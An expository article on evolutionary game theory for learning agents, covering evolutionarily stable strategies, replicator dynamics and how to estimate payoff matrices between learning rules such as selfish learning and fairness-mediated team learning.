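# Evolutionarily stable states in games between learning agents

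## The question and the game theory it needs

Evolutionary game theory is the study of populations whose members play a game against one another, and in which more successful ways of playing, called strategies, become more common. Biologists developed it in the 1970s to explain inherited behaviour such as fighting. The same mathematics applies to populations of learning agents, which are animals, people or programs that adjust their behaviour in response to their payoffs. The competing strategies are then whole ways of learning, and the question is which of them, or which mixture, would last.

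In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022) ask this question about two learning rules. Their agents play the donation game for many rounds. In each round, a player can give up 1 point so that the other player gains 2. If both give, each gains 1, but a player who doesn't give while the other does gains 2. A player's strategy consists of five probabilities, one for giving in the first round and one for giving after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Players learn by revising these probabilities. At each step, a player considers a slightly altered strategy and works out what it would have earned with it.

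A selfish learner adopts the altered version if its own payoff would rise. A learner using the rival rule, which McAvoy and colleagues call fairness-mediated team learning (FMTL), randomly tests either whether the change raises the sum of the two players' payoffs or whether it narrows the gap between them. The wider the current gap, the more often the learner uses the gap test.

With two learning rules, a match can pair the first rule with itself, the second with itself, or one with the other. These three kinds of match give a table of four payoffs, because the two sides of a mixed match each have their own payoff.

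| Payoff to the row learner | against a selfish learner | against an FMTL learner |
|---|---|---|
| **Selfish** | a_SS | a_SF |
| **FMTL** | a_FS | a_FF |

Suppose nearly everyone is a selfish learner and a few FMTL learners appear. Both types meet selfish learners almost every time, so the newcomers earn about a_FS and the residents about a_SS. If a_FS is larger, the newcomers invade, meaning that their share of the population grows. In the simulations, when learning ran until neither player's strategy changed, only about 6% of selfish pairs reached mutual cooperation. Most ended in mutual defection, with a payoff near 0. With one FMTL learner in the pair, most runs ended near the cooperative payoff of 1 for each player, so FMTL invades.

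The result depends on the number of learning steps, called the learning horizon, and each horizon has its own payoff table. With fewer than about 20 steps, the selfish rule earns more against either opponent and takes over. FMTL does the same after about 60 steps. In between, whichever rule is already common stays common.

The donation game in this example is the stage game, the game in which agents choose actions and earn payoffs. Each learning rule, with its objective, parameters and starting point, is an agent type. The four numbers form the payoff matrix of a meta-game whose strategies are the agent types. McAvoy and colleagues call this meta-game a "supergame".

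### Symmetric games and three examples

A two-player game is symmetric when both players have the same strategies and a player's payoff depends only on its own strategy and its opponent's, not on whether it is the row or column player. One matrix A then describes the whole game. The entry a_ij is the payoff to a player using strategy i against an opponent using strategy j, and the opponent's payoff is a_ji. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, a survey of games estimated from simulation, write the condition as A = Bᵀ, where B holds the column player's payoffs.

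Three symmetric games with two actions recur in this literature. Authors usually call the actions "cooperate" and "defect" and write the four payoffs as R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting against a cooperator, and S for cooperating against a defector.

The prisoner's dilemma has the payoff ranking T > R > P > S. Defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does, although both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

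| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 5 | 1 |

In the snowdrift game the ranking is T > R > S > P. Two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift. Each would rather the other did the shovelling, but shovelling alone is better than staying stuck. Biologists know the same game as hawk–dove. Two animals contest a prize worth 2. Two Doves share it. A Hawk facing a Dove takes it all. Two Hawks fight until one wins the prize and the other suffers an injury worth −6, so each gets −2 on average.

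| Hawk–dove (snowdrift) | Dove | Hawk |
|---|---|---|
| **Dove** (cooperate) | 1 | 0 |
| **Hawk** (defect) | 2 | −2 |

The stag hunt has the ranking R > T > P > S. Two hunters can catch a stag if they cooperate, or either can catch a hare alone. Cooperation is the best reply to cooperation, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing.

| Stag hunt | Stag (cooperate) | Hare (defect) |
|---|---|---|
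| **Stag** | 4 | 0 |
| **Hare** | 3 | 2 |

Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2026), in *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, classify their stage games by the signs of T − R, the gain from defecting on a cooperator, and P − S, the gain from defecting on a defector. If both are positive, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If only T − R is positive, it is a snowdrift game, and if only P − S is positive, it is a stag hunt. If both are negative, it is a harmony game, in which cooperation always gives the higher payoff.

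The same patterns appear in the meta-game. McAvoy and colleagues found that, for short horizons, the payoff matrix between their two learning rules was itself a prisoner's dilemma, with FMTL as the cooperative strategy.

Comparing the entries in column j shows which strategies succeed in a population of type j. Comparing a_ij with a_ji instead is an easy mistake, and it shows only which player earned more in a single match. In hawk–dove, a Hawk earns 2 when it meets a Dove, and the Dove earns 0. But in a population of Hawks, a rare Dove still earns 0 while the Hawks earn −2 against each other, so the Dove spreads.

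### Evolutionarily stable strategies

Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, wanted to explain why animals of the same species so seldom fight to the death, without supposing that they hold back for the good of the species. They looked for a strategy that no rare alternative could beat once most of the population used it, and named it an evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS. Write E(I, J) for the expected payoff of strategy I against strategy J. Then I is an ESS if, for every other strategy J, one of these two conditions holds:

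1. E(I, I) > E(J, I), or
2. E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J).

Under the first condition, I does better against itself than J does against I, so a rare J starts to decline immediately. The second condition applies when J does exactly as well against I as I does against itself, and it requires that I do better against J than J does against itself.

The need for the second condition is clearer when J has some definite small share ε of the population, as Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, showed. The average payoffs are then:

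- for I: (1 − ε) E(I, I) + ε E(I, J)
- for J: (1 − ε) E(J, I) + ε E(J, J)

When ε is tiny, the first terms determine which strategy has the higher payoff, unless they are equal. In that case, only the rare meetings with J can make the payoffs differ.

In the prisoner's dilemma, defection meets the first condition (1 > 0) and cooperation does not (3 < 5), so defection is the only ESS. In the stag hunt, both actions meet it (4 > 3 and 2 > 0), so a game can have more than one ESS. Maynard Smith noted that a population's initial composition then determines which one it reaches.

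Ties are easy to overlook, and the 1973 paper contains a good example. Maynard Smith and Price simulated 2,000 contests for each pairing of five fighting strategies and tabulated the average payoffs. The example involves three of these strategies. Mouse never fights dangerously and flees from anyone who does. Retaliator fights dangerously only in reply to an attack. Prober-Retaliator occasionally tries a dangerous move and continues if the opponent does not hit back.

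| Payoff to the row strategy | Mouse | Retaliator | Prober-Retaliator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mouse** | 29.0 | 29.0 | 17.2 |
| **Retaliator** | 29.0 | 29.0 | 23.1 |
| **Prober-Retaliator** | 56.7 | 26.9 | 21.9 |

Retaliator is not an ESS by the formal definition in Maynard Smith and Price's paper, although they call it one earlier in the paper "since no other strategy does better, though Mouse does equally well". Retaliator and Mouse each score 29.0 against themselves and against each other, so the second condition fails. Mice can therefore drift into a population of Retaliators. Once they exceed about 7% of the population, a rare Prober-Retaliator scores higher than the Retaliators do, because it does very well against Mice. Maynard Smith and Price give the 7% threshold themselves, so they were aware of the weakness even though they kept the label. Learning agents can produce the same kind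 of tie whenever two types behave identically until some third type provokes them.

In hawk–dove neither pure strategy is an ESS, since Hawks invade Doves (2 > 1) and Doves invade Hawks (0 > −2). A mixed strategy, which plays Hawk with some probability p and Dove otherwise, can still be one. Against an opponent who plays Hawk with probability p, the two actions earn:

- Hawk: −2p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − 4p
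- Dove: 0 × p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 − p

The two payoffs are equal, at 2/3, when p = 1/3. If they were unequal, a mutant could gain by always playing the better action, so 1/3 is the only candidate. Every strategy earns 2/3 against this candidate, so the first condition is a tie for every mutant and the second decides whether the candidate is an ESS. Against a mutant that plays Hawk with probability q, the candidate earns (1/3 − q)(1 − 3q) = 3(1/3 − q)² more than the mutant earns against itself. This difference is positive for every q other than 1/3, so playing Hawk with probability 1/3 is an ESS.

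Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, concluded that the ESS in symmetric contests is likely to be mixed. A game with two pure strategies always has an ESS, except when payoffs are exactly tied, but a game with three or more may have none. Maynard Smith reports a computer simulation of a three-strategy game without an ESS, in which the population cycled and never settled. Larger matrices need a more systematic test for mixed ESSs than this two-action calculation.

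### The replicator equation

The ESS conditions compare payoffs and leave out how a population changes over time. The usual way to supply the missing dynamics is the replicator equation. Let x_i be the share of type i, so that the list of all the shares is the population state and adds up to one. Then

dx_i/dt = x_i (f_i − f̄), where f_i = Σ_j a_ij x_j and f̄ = Σ_i x_i f_i.

The left-hand side is the rate at which type i's share changes. The quantity f_i is the average payoff of type i in the present population: its payoff against each type, weighted by the chance of meeting that type. The population's overall average is f̄. A type that earns more than the average gains share and a type that earns less loses it, in proportion to the difference. The factor x_i in front makes growth proportional to the number of agents already of that type, as it would be if they reproduced or if others copied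 them. (Some learning rules inside a single agent obey the same equation, which is a separate use of it.)

Because the equation has the factor x_i and no mutation term, a type with no share of the population stays at zero. A population of one type therefore never changes, however bad that type is, and an analyst has to add a small share of another type to find out whether the state is stable.

For hawk–dove, with x the share of Hawks, the equation reduces to dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − 3x). Hawks increase when x is below one third and decrease when it is above. If a disturbance raises their share to 40%, Hawks earn 0.4 and Doves 0.6, so the share falls back toward one third. For the stag hunt, with x the share of stag hunters, the equation is dx/dt = x(1 − x)(3x − 2). Stag hunting takes over if x starts above two thirds and dies out if it starts below. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperators decline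 from any starting point.

Coexistence, bistability and dominance are three of the four outcomes that McAvoy and colleagues list for a population of two types. The fourth is neutrality, where the two types have equal payoffs in every mixture and their proportions don't change.

### A stable strategy and a stable population

An ESS is a strategy, while an evolutionarily stable state is a composition of the population that selection restores after a small disturbance. In hawk–dove, the same solution can mean that every animal plays Hawk a third of the time, or that a third of the animals always play Hawk and the rest never do. Maynard Smith allowed for both interpretations. With learning agents, the first would mean a single type of agent that picks its learning rule at random before each match. Analysts usually mean the second, in which several types are present in fixed proportions.

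When agents meet at random in pairs, an agent gets the same average payoff against a random member of a population with shares p as against a single opponent who mixes in proportions p. The ESS conditions therefore apply unchanged to population states. Wellman and colleagues state that every ESS is an asymptotically stable point of the replicator equation, which means that shares starting close enough to it return to it. With only two types, every asymptotically stable point is also an ESS.

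With three or more types the reverse can fail. The following matrix is an example.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X** | 0 | 6 | −4 |
| **Y** | −3 | 0 | 5 |
| **Z** | −1 | 3 | 0 |

When each type has a third of the population, all three earn 2/3. If a few extra X are added, X at first grows further. But Y, the type that X profits from, shrinks fastest, so X's gain reverses and the shares spiral back to one third each. This population state is evolutionarily stable, but the corresponding mixed strategy is not an ESS. Against the mixture, X and the mixture both earn 2/3, but against X, X earns 0 and the mixture earns −4/3. An analyst who checks only the ESS conditions can therefore miss a mixture that selection would maintain.

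### Two levels of adaptation

Agents in a meta-game adapt at two speeds. Within a match, each agent keeps its type but learns step by step, changing its behaviour in the stage game. Over many matches, the shares of the types change. Couto and colleagues build their model the same way, with learners that differ only in payoff sensitivity, which is how strongly payoff differences affect their choices. Each learner's sensitivity is fixed in the short run but evolves in the long run according to the average payoffs it brings.

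The separation of speeds makes a single matrix possible. If learning finishes before the shares have moved noticeably, one expected payoff summarises the learning process for each pairing, and a_ij can serve as a constant in the replicator equation. Without the separation, types gain or lose share based on payoffs from incomplete learning, and the outcome may be different. When McAvoy and colleagues let learning rules change about as fast as the strategies being learned, selection favoured the selfish rule.

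Results at one level do not carry over to the other. Defection is the only ESS of the donation game played once, but in the meta-game built on it, the learner type that brings about cooperation takes over. Within a match, an FMTL learner tries to raise the players' total payoff or narrow the gap between their payoffs, but the meta-game matrix records the learner's own payoff, which alone determines whether its type spreads.

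### Where the method came from

The 1973 paper already contained most of the procedure: a list of strategies, simulated contests for all fifteen pairings, a table of averages and a stability test on each column. It did not include learning, since Maynard Smith and Price assumed that the animals remembered nothing of earlier contests. The biologist C. B. Harley later asked which learning rules would be evolutionarily stable, and concluded that such rules must learn the ESS of the game. *The evolutionary consequences of learning under competition* identifies several problems with that analysis. The most important is that Harley treated each learner as facing a fixed, averaged environment, when in a real match the opponent is learning too. A matrix filled in from matches between learners avoids this error, because each cell records what happens while both sides adapt.

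The political scientist Robert Axelrod made the all-against-all format famous in the 1980s with two computer tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, using the payoffs in the table above. Every program played every other program, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random, and its average score determined its rank. Tit for tat, which cooperates first and then repeats the opponent's last move, won both tournaments, against 14 entries and then against 63.

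Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the tournament's surviving code running again and repeated the event 25,000 times. Tit for tat won about 63% of the reruns, and a similar but more elaborate strategy by Otto Borufsen won about 31%. When Knight and colleagues added further strategies, they found that the original field had been especially favourable to tit for tat. A tournament score averages one row of the payoff matrix with equal weight on every entrant, so it depends heavily on which strategies enter. An evolutionary analysis starts from the same matrix but weights each opponent by its current share of the population, which changes as successful strategies spread.

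Computer scientists came to the method through work on markets. William Walsh and colleagues, working with a group at IBM, studied pricing and bidding games with up to twenty agents and three rule-of-thumb strategies. These games were too complicated to write down as equations. Wellman and colleagues say that Walsh's 2002 paper with this group was the first explicit argument for analysing games estimated from simulation with both equilibrium and evolutionary tools. The paper also introduced the heuristic payoff table, which lists how many players use each strategy and what each strategy then earns. In a symmetric game it does not matter which player uses which strategy, so the table stays small. Twenty agents with three strategies need 231 rows, while a full list of who plays what would need about 3.5 billion. The payoff matrix between types is the two-player case of such a table.

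## Defining the agent types and what counts as their payoff

Before running any match, an analyst has to decide what an agent type includes, whether agents start learning afresh with each new partner, and which payoff to record and when. McAvoy and colleagues make all of these decisions explicitly in their study of selfish learning and fairness-mediated team learning (FMTL). Changing just one of them, the learning horizon, can reverse their result.

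### What a type has to fix

The description of a type should be complete enough for someone else to program the agent from it. McAvoy and colleagues describe a learning rule by four components:

- a distribution over initial strategies, from which the agent draws its behaviour before any learning
- a sampling procedure, which generates the alternative strategies that the agent considers
- one or more objective functions, by which the agent compares an alternative with its current strategy
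- a priority assignment, which gives the probability of using each objective at a given step.

Each strategy is a set of the five probabilities described earlier. Game theorists call these memory-one strategies, because a player's action depends only on the previous round. The first-round probability is p₀, and the other four are p_CC, p_CD, p_DC and p_DD, where the first letter is the player's own last action and the second is its partner's. For a player who always defects, all five are 0. For tit for tat, p₀, p_CC and p_DC are 1, and p_CD and p_DD are 0.

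Two memory-one strategies determine the expected payoffs of a repeated game, so there is no need to simulate its rounds. Let ν₀ be the probabilities of the four outcomes in the first round, M the matrix of probabilities of moving from one outcome to another, and λ the probability that another round follows. A player's average payoff per round is then

π = (1 − λ) ν₀ (I − λM)⁻¹ u,

where I is the identity matrix and u lists the player's payoffs R, S, T and P. McAvoy and colleagues set λ to 0.999, which gives games of 1,000 rounds on average. One learning step therefore follows a whole repeated game and not a single round.

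Both of their types draw the five initial probabilities from a distribution that favours values near 0 and 1, and both then learn by local random search. The learner picks one of its five probabilities, adds a random number between −0.1 and 0.1, and cuts the result off at 0 or 1 if necessary. It adopts the altered strategy if this gives a higher value of its objective against the partner's current strategy. The two types differ only in their objectives. With π_X for the learner's own payoff and π_Y for its partner's, these are:

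- selfish learning: π_X
- FMTL, efficiency: π_X + π_Y
- FMTL, fairness: −|π_X − π_Y|

At each step an FMTL learner uses the efficiency objective with probability

ω = exp(−(π_X − π_Y)² / 2σ²)

and the fairness objective otherwise. The parameter σ is the learner's tolerance of inequality. In the donation game σ is 0.1. The learner then always uses the efficiency objective when payoffs are equal, uses it 61% of the time when they differ by 0.1, and uses it only 1% of the time when they differ by 0.3.

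An agent's parameters are part of its type, and how the analyst chose them affects how to judge the result. For each stage game, McAvoy and colleagues tried 100 values of σ and, in most cases, kept the one with which FMTL earned the most against a selfish learner. FMTL is therefore a slightly different type in different games, and they tuned it against its rival, while the selfish rule has no corresponding parameter to tune. They report qualitatively similar results with σ = 0.25 in all the main examples, so the tuning probably does not explain their findings. They also varied the size of the search steps and never found a value that reversed the ranking of the two rules. An analyst who tunes one of the competing types should run similar checks.

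### Stage-game payoffs and the agents' own objectives

The payoff matrix records π_X for every type because only a type's payoff in the stage game determines whether it spreads. This includes FMTL learners, even though they never use π_X alone as their objective.

Scoring each type by its own objective would also give absurd results. If an FMTL learner and its partner both defect in every round of the donation game, each earns 0, yet the fairness objective is at its maximum, which is also 0. If the learner then cooperates in every round while its partner keeps defecting, the learner's payoff falls to −1 and its partner's rises to 2. The efficiency objective rises from 0 to 1, although the learner is worse off and its type would become less common. There is also no common scale for comparing one agent's fairness with another's earnings.

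Objectives affect the matrix indirectly, through the behaviour they produce and the partner's response to it. Economists have long studied preferences this way, in what they call the indirect evolutionary approach. They distinguish subjective payoffs, which guide a player's choices, from objective payoffs, which determine whether the player's preferences spread. An unselfish player loses some objective payoff through its own choices but may gain more from its partner's response. In many of these models, the players can observe each other's preferences and play an equilibrium from the outset. The learners in McAvoy and colleagues' model have no information about each other's objectives and must find an equilibrium step by step. In all their examples, two selfish learners could also sustain the payoffs that two FMTL learners reach, but they are less likely to reach them.

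An analyst can read a programmed agent's objective from its code but has to infer a person's, and the assumption that people simply maximise their earnings can be wrong. McAvoy and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which students played 60 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a computer program, without knowing that their opponent was a program. Some students faced a generous program and others an extortionate one, which always earned at least as much as the student did. Against both programs, students earned the most by cooperating in every round, and the financial gain from cooperating more was the same. Both groups cooperated about 31% of the time at first. By the last three rounds, the rate was 85% against the generous program but only 33% against the extortionate one. FMTL predicts such a difference and selfish learning does not. The groups had only 16 students each,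 and the difference disappeared when participants knew that they were playing against a program. An analyst who models human learners as a type would therefore have to specify what those learners believe about their opponent.

### Starting afresh or carrying strategies over

In the FMTL study, each learner starts from a random strategy and stays with one partner throughout. If agents instead carry their strategies from one partner to the next, the outcome can change completely.

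McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin (2021), in *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations*, compared fixed and changing partners in populations of 1,000 selfish learners. These agents learn by gradient ascent, shifting all their probabilities slightly after each game in the direction that raises their own payoff fastest. The stage game was the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. When the agents stayed in fixed pairs, the average payoff ended only slightly above 1. When they changed partners at random after every learning step, the average fell at first and then rose to 3, so the whole population had learned to cooperate. Most agents initially learned to defect, but a few still had strategies close to tit for tat, which made cooperation profitable for whoever met them. This recovery depends on a varied starting population, and changing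 partners does not help if everyone begins by always defecting.

The comparison is reversed in the battle of the sexes, where fixed pairs did better than agents with changing partners. Players in this game do best when they choose different actions, but each of the two ways to do so favours a different player. Fixed pairs soon settled on one of them and came close to the highest possible average payoff. Agents with changing partners had difficulty because an action learned with one partner could be wrong with the next.

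Whether agents start learning afresh with each opponent determines whether a payoff matrix between types can describe the situation. If they do, the expected payoff a_ij of type i against type j depends only on i and j. If they carry their strategies over, a_ij is no longer a constant, because it also depends on whom they met before and therefore on the composition of the population.

The learning rate, which scales how far an agent moves at each step, can change where a population ends up. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, simulated 2,500 selfish gradient learners, each of which adjusted its strategy to the whole population at once. Each strategy was simpler than a memory-one strategy and consisted of two probabilities of cooperating, p after the partner cooperated and q after the partner defected. When all agents had a learning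 rate of 0.2, the population ended in unconditional defection. When the rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39, with the same average, it ended close to generous tit for tat, which always returns cooperation and forgives some defections. The agents quickly stopped forgiving defection in both cases, but when the rates varied, the slow learners kept their high values of p long enough to make cooperation profitable again for the others.

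A fast learner in such a population may end up cooperating or defecting depending on how many slow learners there are, and no table of two-player matches would show this. Capturing this effect requires measuring each type's average payoff f_i directly in populations of several compositions, instead of calculating it from f_i = Σ_j a_ij x_j. The replicator equation still applies with these measured payoffs, but the stability tests that use the matrix entries do not.

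### Payoff during learning or after it

McAvoy and colleagues write a_ij(n) for the expected payoff of type i against type j at a learning horizon of n steps. These values are readings taken at step n. They are the payoffs of the strategies that the two learners have reached by then, and they leave out whatever the learners earned or lost on the way. The other option is to average the payoffs over all steps up to n:

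ā_ij(n) = (1/n) Σ_k a_ij(k), with k running from 1 to n.

Payoff at a single step and average payoff up to that step can rank the two types differently. In the donation game, an FMTL learner paired with a selfish one earns less than selfish learners earn from each other until about step 60, and more from then on. The two types' single-step payoffs are therefore equal at about step 60, but FMTL's average is still lower because it includes the earlier shortfall. The average catches up only when FMTL's later gains have made up for that shortfall.

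The appropriate measure depends on when the agents' earnings start to count. The payoff at step n suits agents that finish training before they are used, while an average payoff suits agents that keep learning during use, such as a program that sets prices while still learning how its competitors behave.

Theorists sometimes average payoffs over an unlimited future, so no finite period of learning affects the score. *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games* (2015) defines a "learning game" in this way, in which players choose learning rules and receive their average long-run payoffs. Its main result concerns uncoupled rules, which do not use the other player's payoffs. If such a rule reaches a Nash equilibrium (a state in which neither player can gain by changing its strategy alone) in every game, the rule is not itself a Nash equilibrium of the learning game. It therefore cannot be evolutionarily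 stable in the learning game under any definition that requires a Nash equilibrium. Selfish learning is uncoupled, but FMTL is not, because both of its objectives include the partner's payoff.

### The donation game at different horizons

McAvoy and colleagues ran the donation game 100,000 times with pairs of selfish learners, stopping each run when neither learner had adopted a new strategy for 10,000 steps. Only about 6% of the pairs reached mutual cooperation, and an even smaller share took turns cooperating.

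The payoffs at that point favour FMTL, but payoffs at shorter horizons may not. FMTL invades selfish learners if a_FS exceeds a_SS and resists invasion by them if a_FF exceeds a_SF.

| Learning steps | Among selfish learners | Among FMTL learners | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than about 20 | a_FS < a_SS | a_FF < a_SF | Selfish learning dominates |
| About 20 to 60 | a_FS < a_SS | a_FF > a_SF | Bistable: the common type stays common |
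| More than about 60 | a_FS > a_SS | a_FF > a_SF | FMTL dominates |

Below about 20 steps, this is the prisoner's dilemma between learning rules mentioned earlier, since two FMTL learners still earn more than two selfish ones. Beyond about 60 steps, FMTL takes over even if only one in a thousand agents uses it at the start. McAvoy and colleagues also calculated what happens if agents meet only their neighbours on a network, where learners of the same type tend to cluster. FMTL may then need fewer steps to take over.

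In every game the researchers studied, an FMTL learner earned no more than its selfish partner at any horizon (a_SF ≥ a_FS), yet FMTL still drives selfish learning out of most of these games. A rare Dove spreads among Hawks in the same way, although it earns less than every Hawk it meets.

The FMTL learner's early losses and later gains both result from its two objectives, efficiency and fairness. Suppose that both players start by always defecting. Two selfish learners would never leave this state. An FMTL learner paired with a selfish one uses its efficiency objective because their payoffs are equal, and it begins to cooperate occasionally, since each act of cooperation lowers its own payoff by 1 but raises its partner's by 2. The selfish partner has no reason to respond yet. As the gap between their payoffs widens, the FMTL learner switches to its fairness objective and adopts changes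 that reduce its partner's advantage. After several of these changes, it may reach a strategy that cooperates much more often after the partner has cooperated than after the partner has defected. The partner can then raise its own payoff by cooperating, and both players move towards full cooperation.

For the simpler strategies with two probabilities, Wolfe and Plotkin derive how strong this conditional response has to be. Let x be the share of rounds in which the selfish player cooperates, and let r = p − q be the difference between its partner's two probabilities. The partner cooperates in a share q + rx of the rounds. With benefit b and cost c, the selfish player's payoff is

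b(q + rx) − cx = bq + (br − c)x,

which increases with x only if r is greater than c/b. In this donation game the partner must be more than 50 percentage points likelier to cooperate after cooperation than after defection. Most strategies drawn at random don't meet this condition, which helps to explain why selfish pairs so often slide into defection.

McAvoy and colleagues tested whether FMTL needs both of its objectives by pairing three modified rules with a selfish learner. A learner that used only the efficiency objective tended to cooperate unconditionally, and its partner exploited it. A learner that used only the fairness objective obtained equal payoffs, but often low ones, because two players who both defect already have equal payoffs. Replacing efficiency with selfishness while keeping fairness gave results much like those of two selfish learners. These tests explain why FMTL does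 well against a selfish learner, but showing how it would fare in a population that also contained the modified rules would require matches between all the types.

### Games in which selfish learning survives

McAvoy and colleagues repeated the analysis with other stage games, including the hero game, a symmetric version of the battle of the sexes. In the table below, "efficient" means that a pair reached the highest possible total payoff. Players achieve this in some games by both cooperating, and in others by taking turns to cooperate.

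| Stage game (R, S, T, P) | Efficient selfish pairs | Efficient mixed pairs | Result at long horizons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donation game (1, −1, 2, 0) | 6% | over 99% | FMTL dominates |
| Prisoner's dilemma, turn-taking best (3, −1, 9, 0) | 5% | over 99% | FMTL dominates |
| Prisoner's dilemma, turn-taking worst (4, 0, 5, 3) | 3% | 20% | FMTL dominates |
| Stag hunt (5, 1, 4, 2) | 63% | 90% | FMTL dominates |
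| Stag hunt, turn-taking worst (4, 0, 3, 2) | 38% | 60% | FMTL dominates |
| Snowdrift (3, 0, 4, −1) | 25% | 98% | FMTL dominates |
| Snowdrift, turn-taking best (3, 0, 9, −1) | over 99% | over 99% | Nearly neutral |
| Hero game (1, 3, 2, 0) | over 99% | over 99% | Nearly neutral |

FMTL takes over in games where selfish pairs often reach an inefficient outcome, even where its own results are poor. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 4, 0, 5 and 3, four out of five mixed pairs fail to reach the efficient outcome. When both players defect, one player switching to cooperation lowers the total payoff from 6 to 5, so an FMTL learner has no incentive to switch, even under its efficiency objective. FMTL dominates because its pairs are less likely to get stuck in mutual defection.

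Selfish learning survives in the last two games because selfish pairs already reach the highest total. In the hero game, one selfish learner typically settles on the action that earns 3 and the other on the action that earns 2. Either may get the better role, so a selfish learner averages 2.5. An FMTL learner and its partner take turns and also earn 2.5 each. McAvoy and colleagues found equal payoffs in only 32% of selfish pairs, compared with more than 99% of mixed pairs. This difference doesn't affect the replicator equation, which uses only average payoffs.

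The same reasoning shows why FMTL cannot invade here. Let m be the highest possible average payoff of a pair. Selfish learners earn a_SS = m among themselves. In a mixed pair, a_FS and a_SF add up to at most 2m, and FMTL never earns more than its partner, so a_FS is at most m. A rule that earned more than its partner could earn more than m. McAvoy and colleagues constructed such a rule for the donation game, designed to earn twice its partner's payoff. Against selfish learners, it earned 1.18 on average and they earned 0.59. Mutual cooperation pays only 1, so FMTL's success against selfish learning does not make it the best possible reply to selfish learners.

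Even in these two games, selfish learning has a clear advantage at shorter horizons because FMTL takes longer to settle on a final pattern of play. In the snowdrift game with turn-taking, a few pairs with an FMTL learner also get stuck in mutual cooperation, where each earns 3 instead of an average of 4.5. At very long horizons the matrix is therefore strictly bistable, but the payoff differences are so small that there is almost no selection between the two rules.

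### Fast-changing rules and the choice of horizon

With a one-step horizon, selfish learning dominated in every game that McAvoy and colleagues studied. A selfish learner adopts a new strategy only when doing so raises its payoff against the partner's current strategy. An FMTL learner may adopt one that lowers its payoff, and the partner has not had time to respond in a way that would make up for the loss.

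This also explains the earlier result that selfish learning prevails when learning rules change about as fast as strategies. If agents abandon a rule after a few learning steps, only its early payoffs affect whether it spreads, so the relevant matrix is the one for small n. FMTL can prevail only if rules change more slowly. A short-horizon matrix still simplifies fast change because it starts every match from fresh strategies. An agent that switched rules mid-match would keep the strategy it had learned under the old rule, and its payoff under the new rule would depend on that strategy.

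The horizon matters for other learning rules too. *Cooperating with Machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2017) ranked 25 algorithms across 144 types of two-player game, using six measures that included success under replicator dynamics. The algorithms learn while they play, so the length of the game limits how much they can learn. Fictitious play, which chooses the best reply to the opponent's past behaviour, ranked 3rd in games of 100 rounds, 12th with 1,000 rounds and 15th with 50,000. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action by trial and error, ranked 19th, 18th and 7th. S++, which switches between ready-made strategies according to whether they meet its current payoff target, ranked first at all three lengths.

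*Non-myopic learning in repeated stochastic games* (2014) found a similar dependence in games where each round consists of several moves. Under replicator dynamics, the algorithm MEGA-S++ became the most common in long interactions in all three games tested. In short interactions, CFR and FolkEgal were the most common in two of the games. CFR had a high average payoff over all pairings but did badly against copies of itself, so it did not become common in long interactions.

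An analyst should therefore report the matrix at several horizons and state which one matches the situation under study. This takes little extra computing when learning starts afresh with each partner, because one long run includes all the shorter horizons. The program only has to save both players' payoffs at, say, steps 1, 3, 10, 30, 100 and 300, and again when learning has stopped. For two types, the report should give a_FS − a_SS and a_FF − a_SF, or their equivalents, at each of these steps. The analyst should do more runs at horizons where a difference changes sign, since a small sampling error there can make one type appear to dominate when the matrix is bistable.

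## Estimating the matrix from matches

After fixing the types and the horizon, an analyst estimates the matrix entries by simulation. The simulation is usually a round robin, in which every type plays every other type and itself.

1. List the ordered pairs. With k types there are k² of them, one for each cell. In a symmetric stage game, one match between i and j gives a payoff for a_ij and another for a_ji, so there are only k(k + 1)/2 distinct pairings to simulate. Five types need 15 and ten types need 55.
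2. Run each pairing n times. Every run starts both agents afresh, with new random numbers, and continues to the longest horizon of interest.
3. Average the results. The estimate of a_ij is type i's mean payoff over its n runs against type j. In a diagonal cell both players are of type i, so their two payoffs go into one average, which counts as a single observation.
4. Attach an error to each cell. The standard error is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the payoff from run to run.
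5. Save the payoffs of the individual runs, because the error of a comparison between cells depends on them.

A run is one observation, however many rounds it contains, because those rounds all share one history of learning. Zawadzki, Lipson and Leyton-Brown (2014), in *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms*, paired 11 learning algorithms in 600 stage games, which made 72,600 matches of 100,000 rounds each. They recorded the last 10,000 rounds of every match, which together give one measurement of where the learning led. They ran each match only once because they wanted averages over many games and had limited computing time. They add that several runs would be essential for understanding how randomised algorithms behave in an individual match. A payoff matrix for a single stage game depends on the results of individual matches, so it needs several runs of each.

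### Stage games with two roles

In many games the two players have different roles, such as buyer and seller, or first and second mover. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a continuing tournament of 39 language models in ten games. The tournament treats "i against j" and "j against i" as different matches, since the order can determine who moves first. In Dark Hex, a board game with hidden moves, the first mover won 61.6% of 2,424 games. The system can also play a match twice from the same random starting conditions with the seats swapped, so that neither model benefits from lucky starting conditions.

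An analyst can turn such a game into a symmetric one by averaging over the roles. Let u₁(i, j) and u₂(i, j) be the payoffs of the first and second player when type i has the first role and type j the second. Then

a_ij = ½ [u₁(i, j) + u₂(j, i)].

This is type i's expected payoff against type j when a coin toss assigns the roles. Estimating it requires matches for all k² ordered pairs, because swapping the roles now changes the match.

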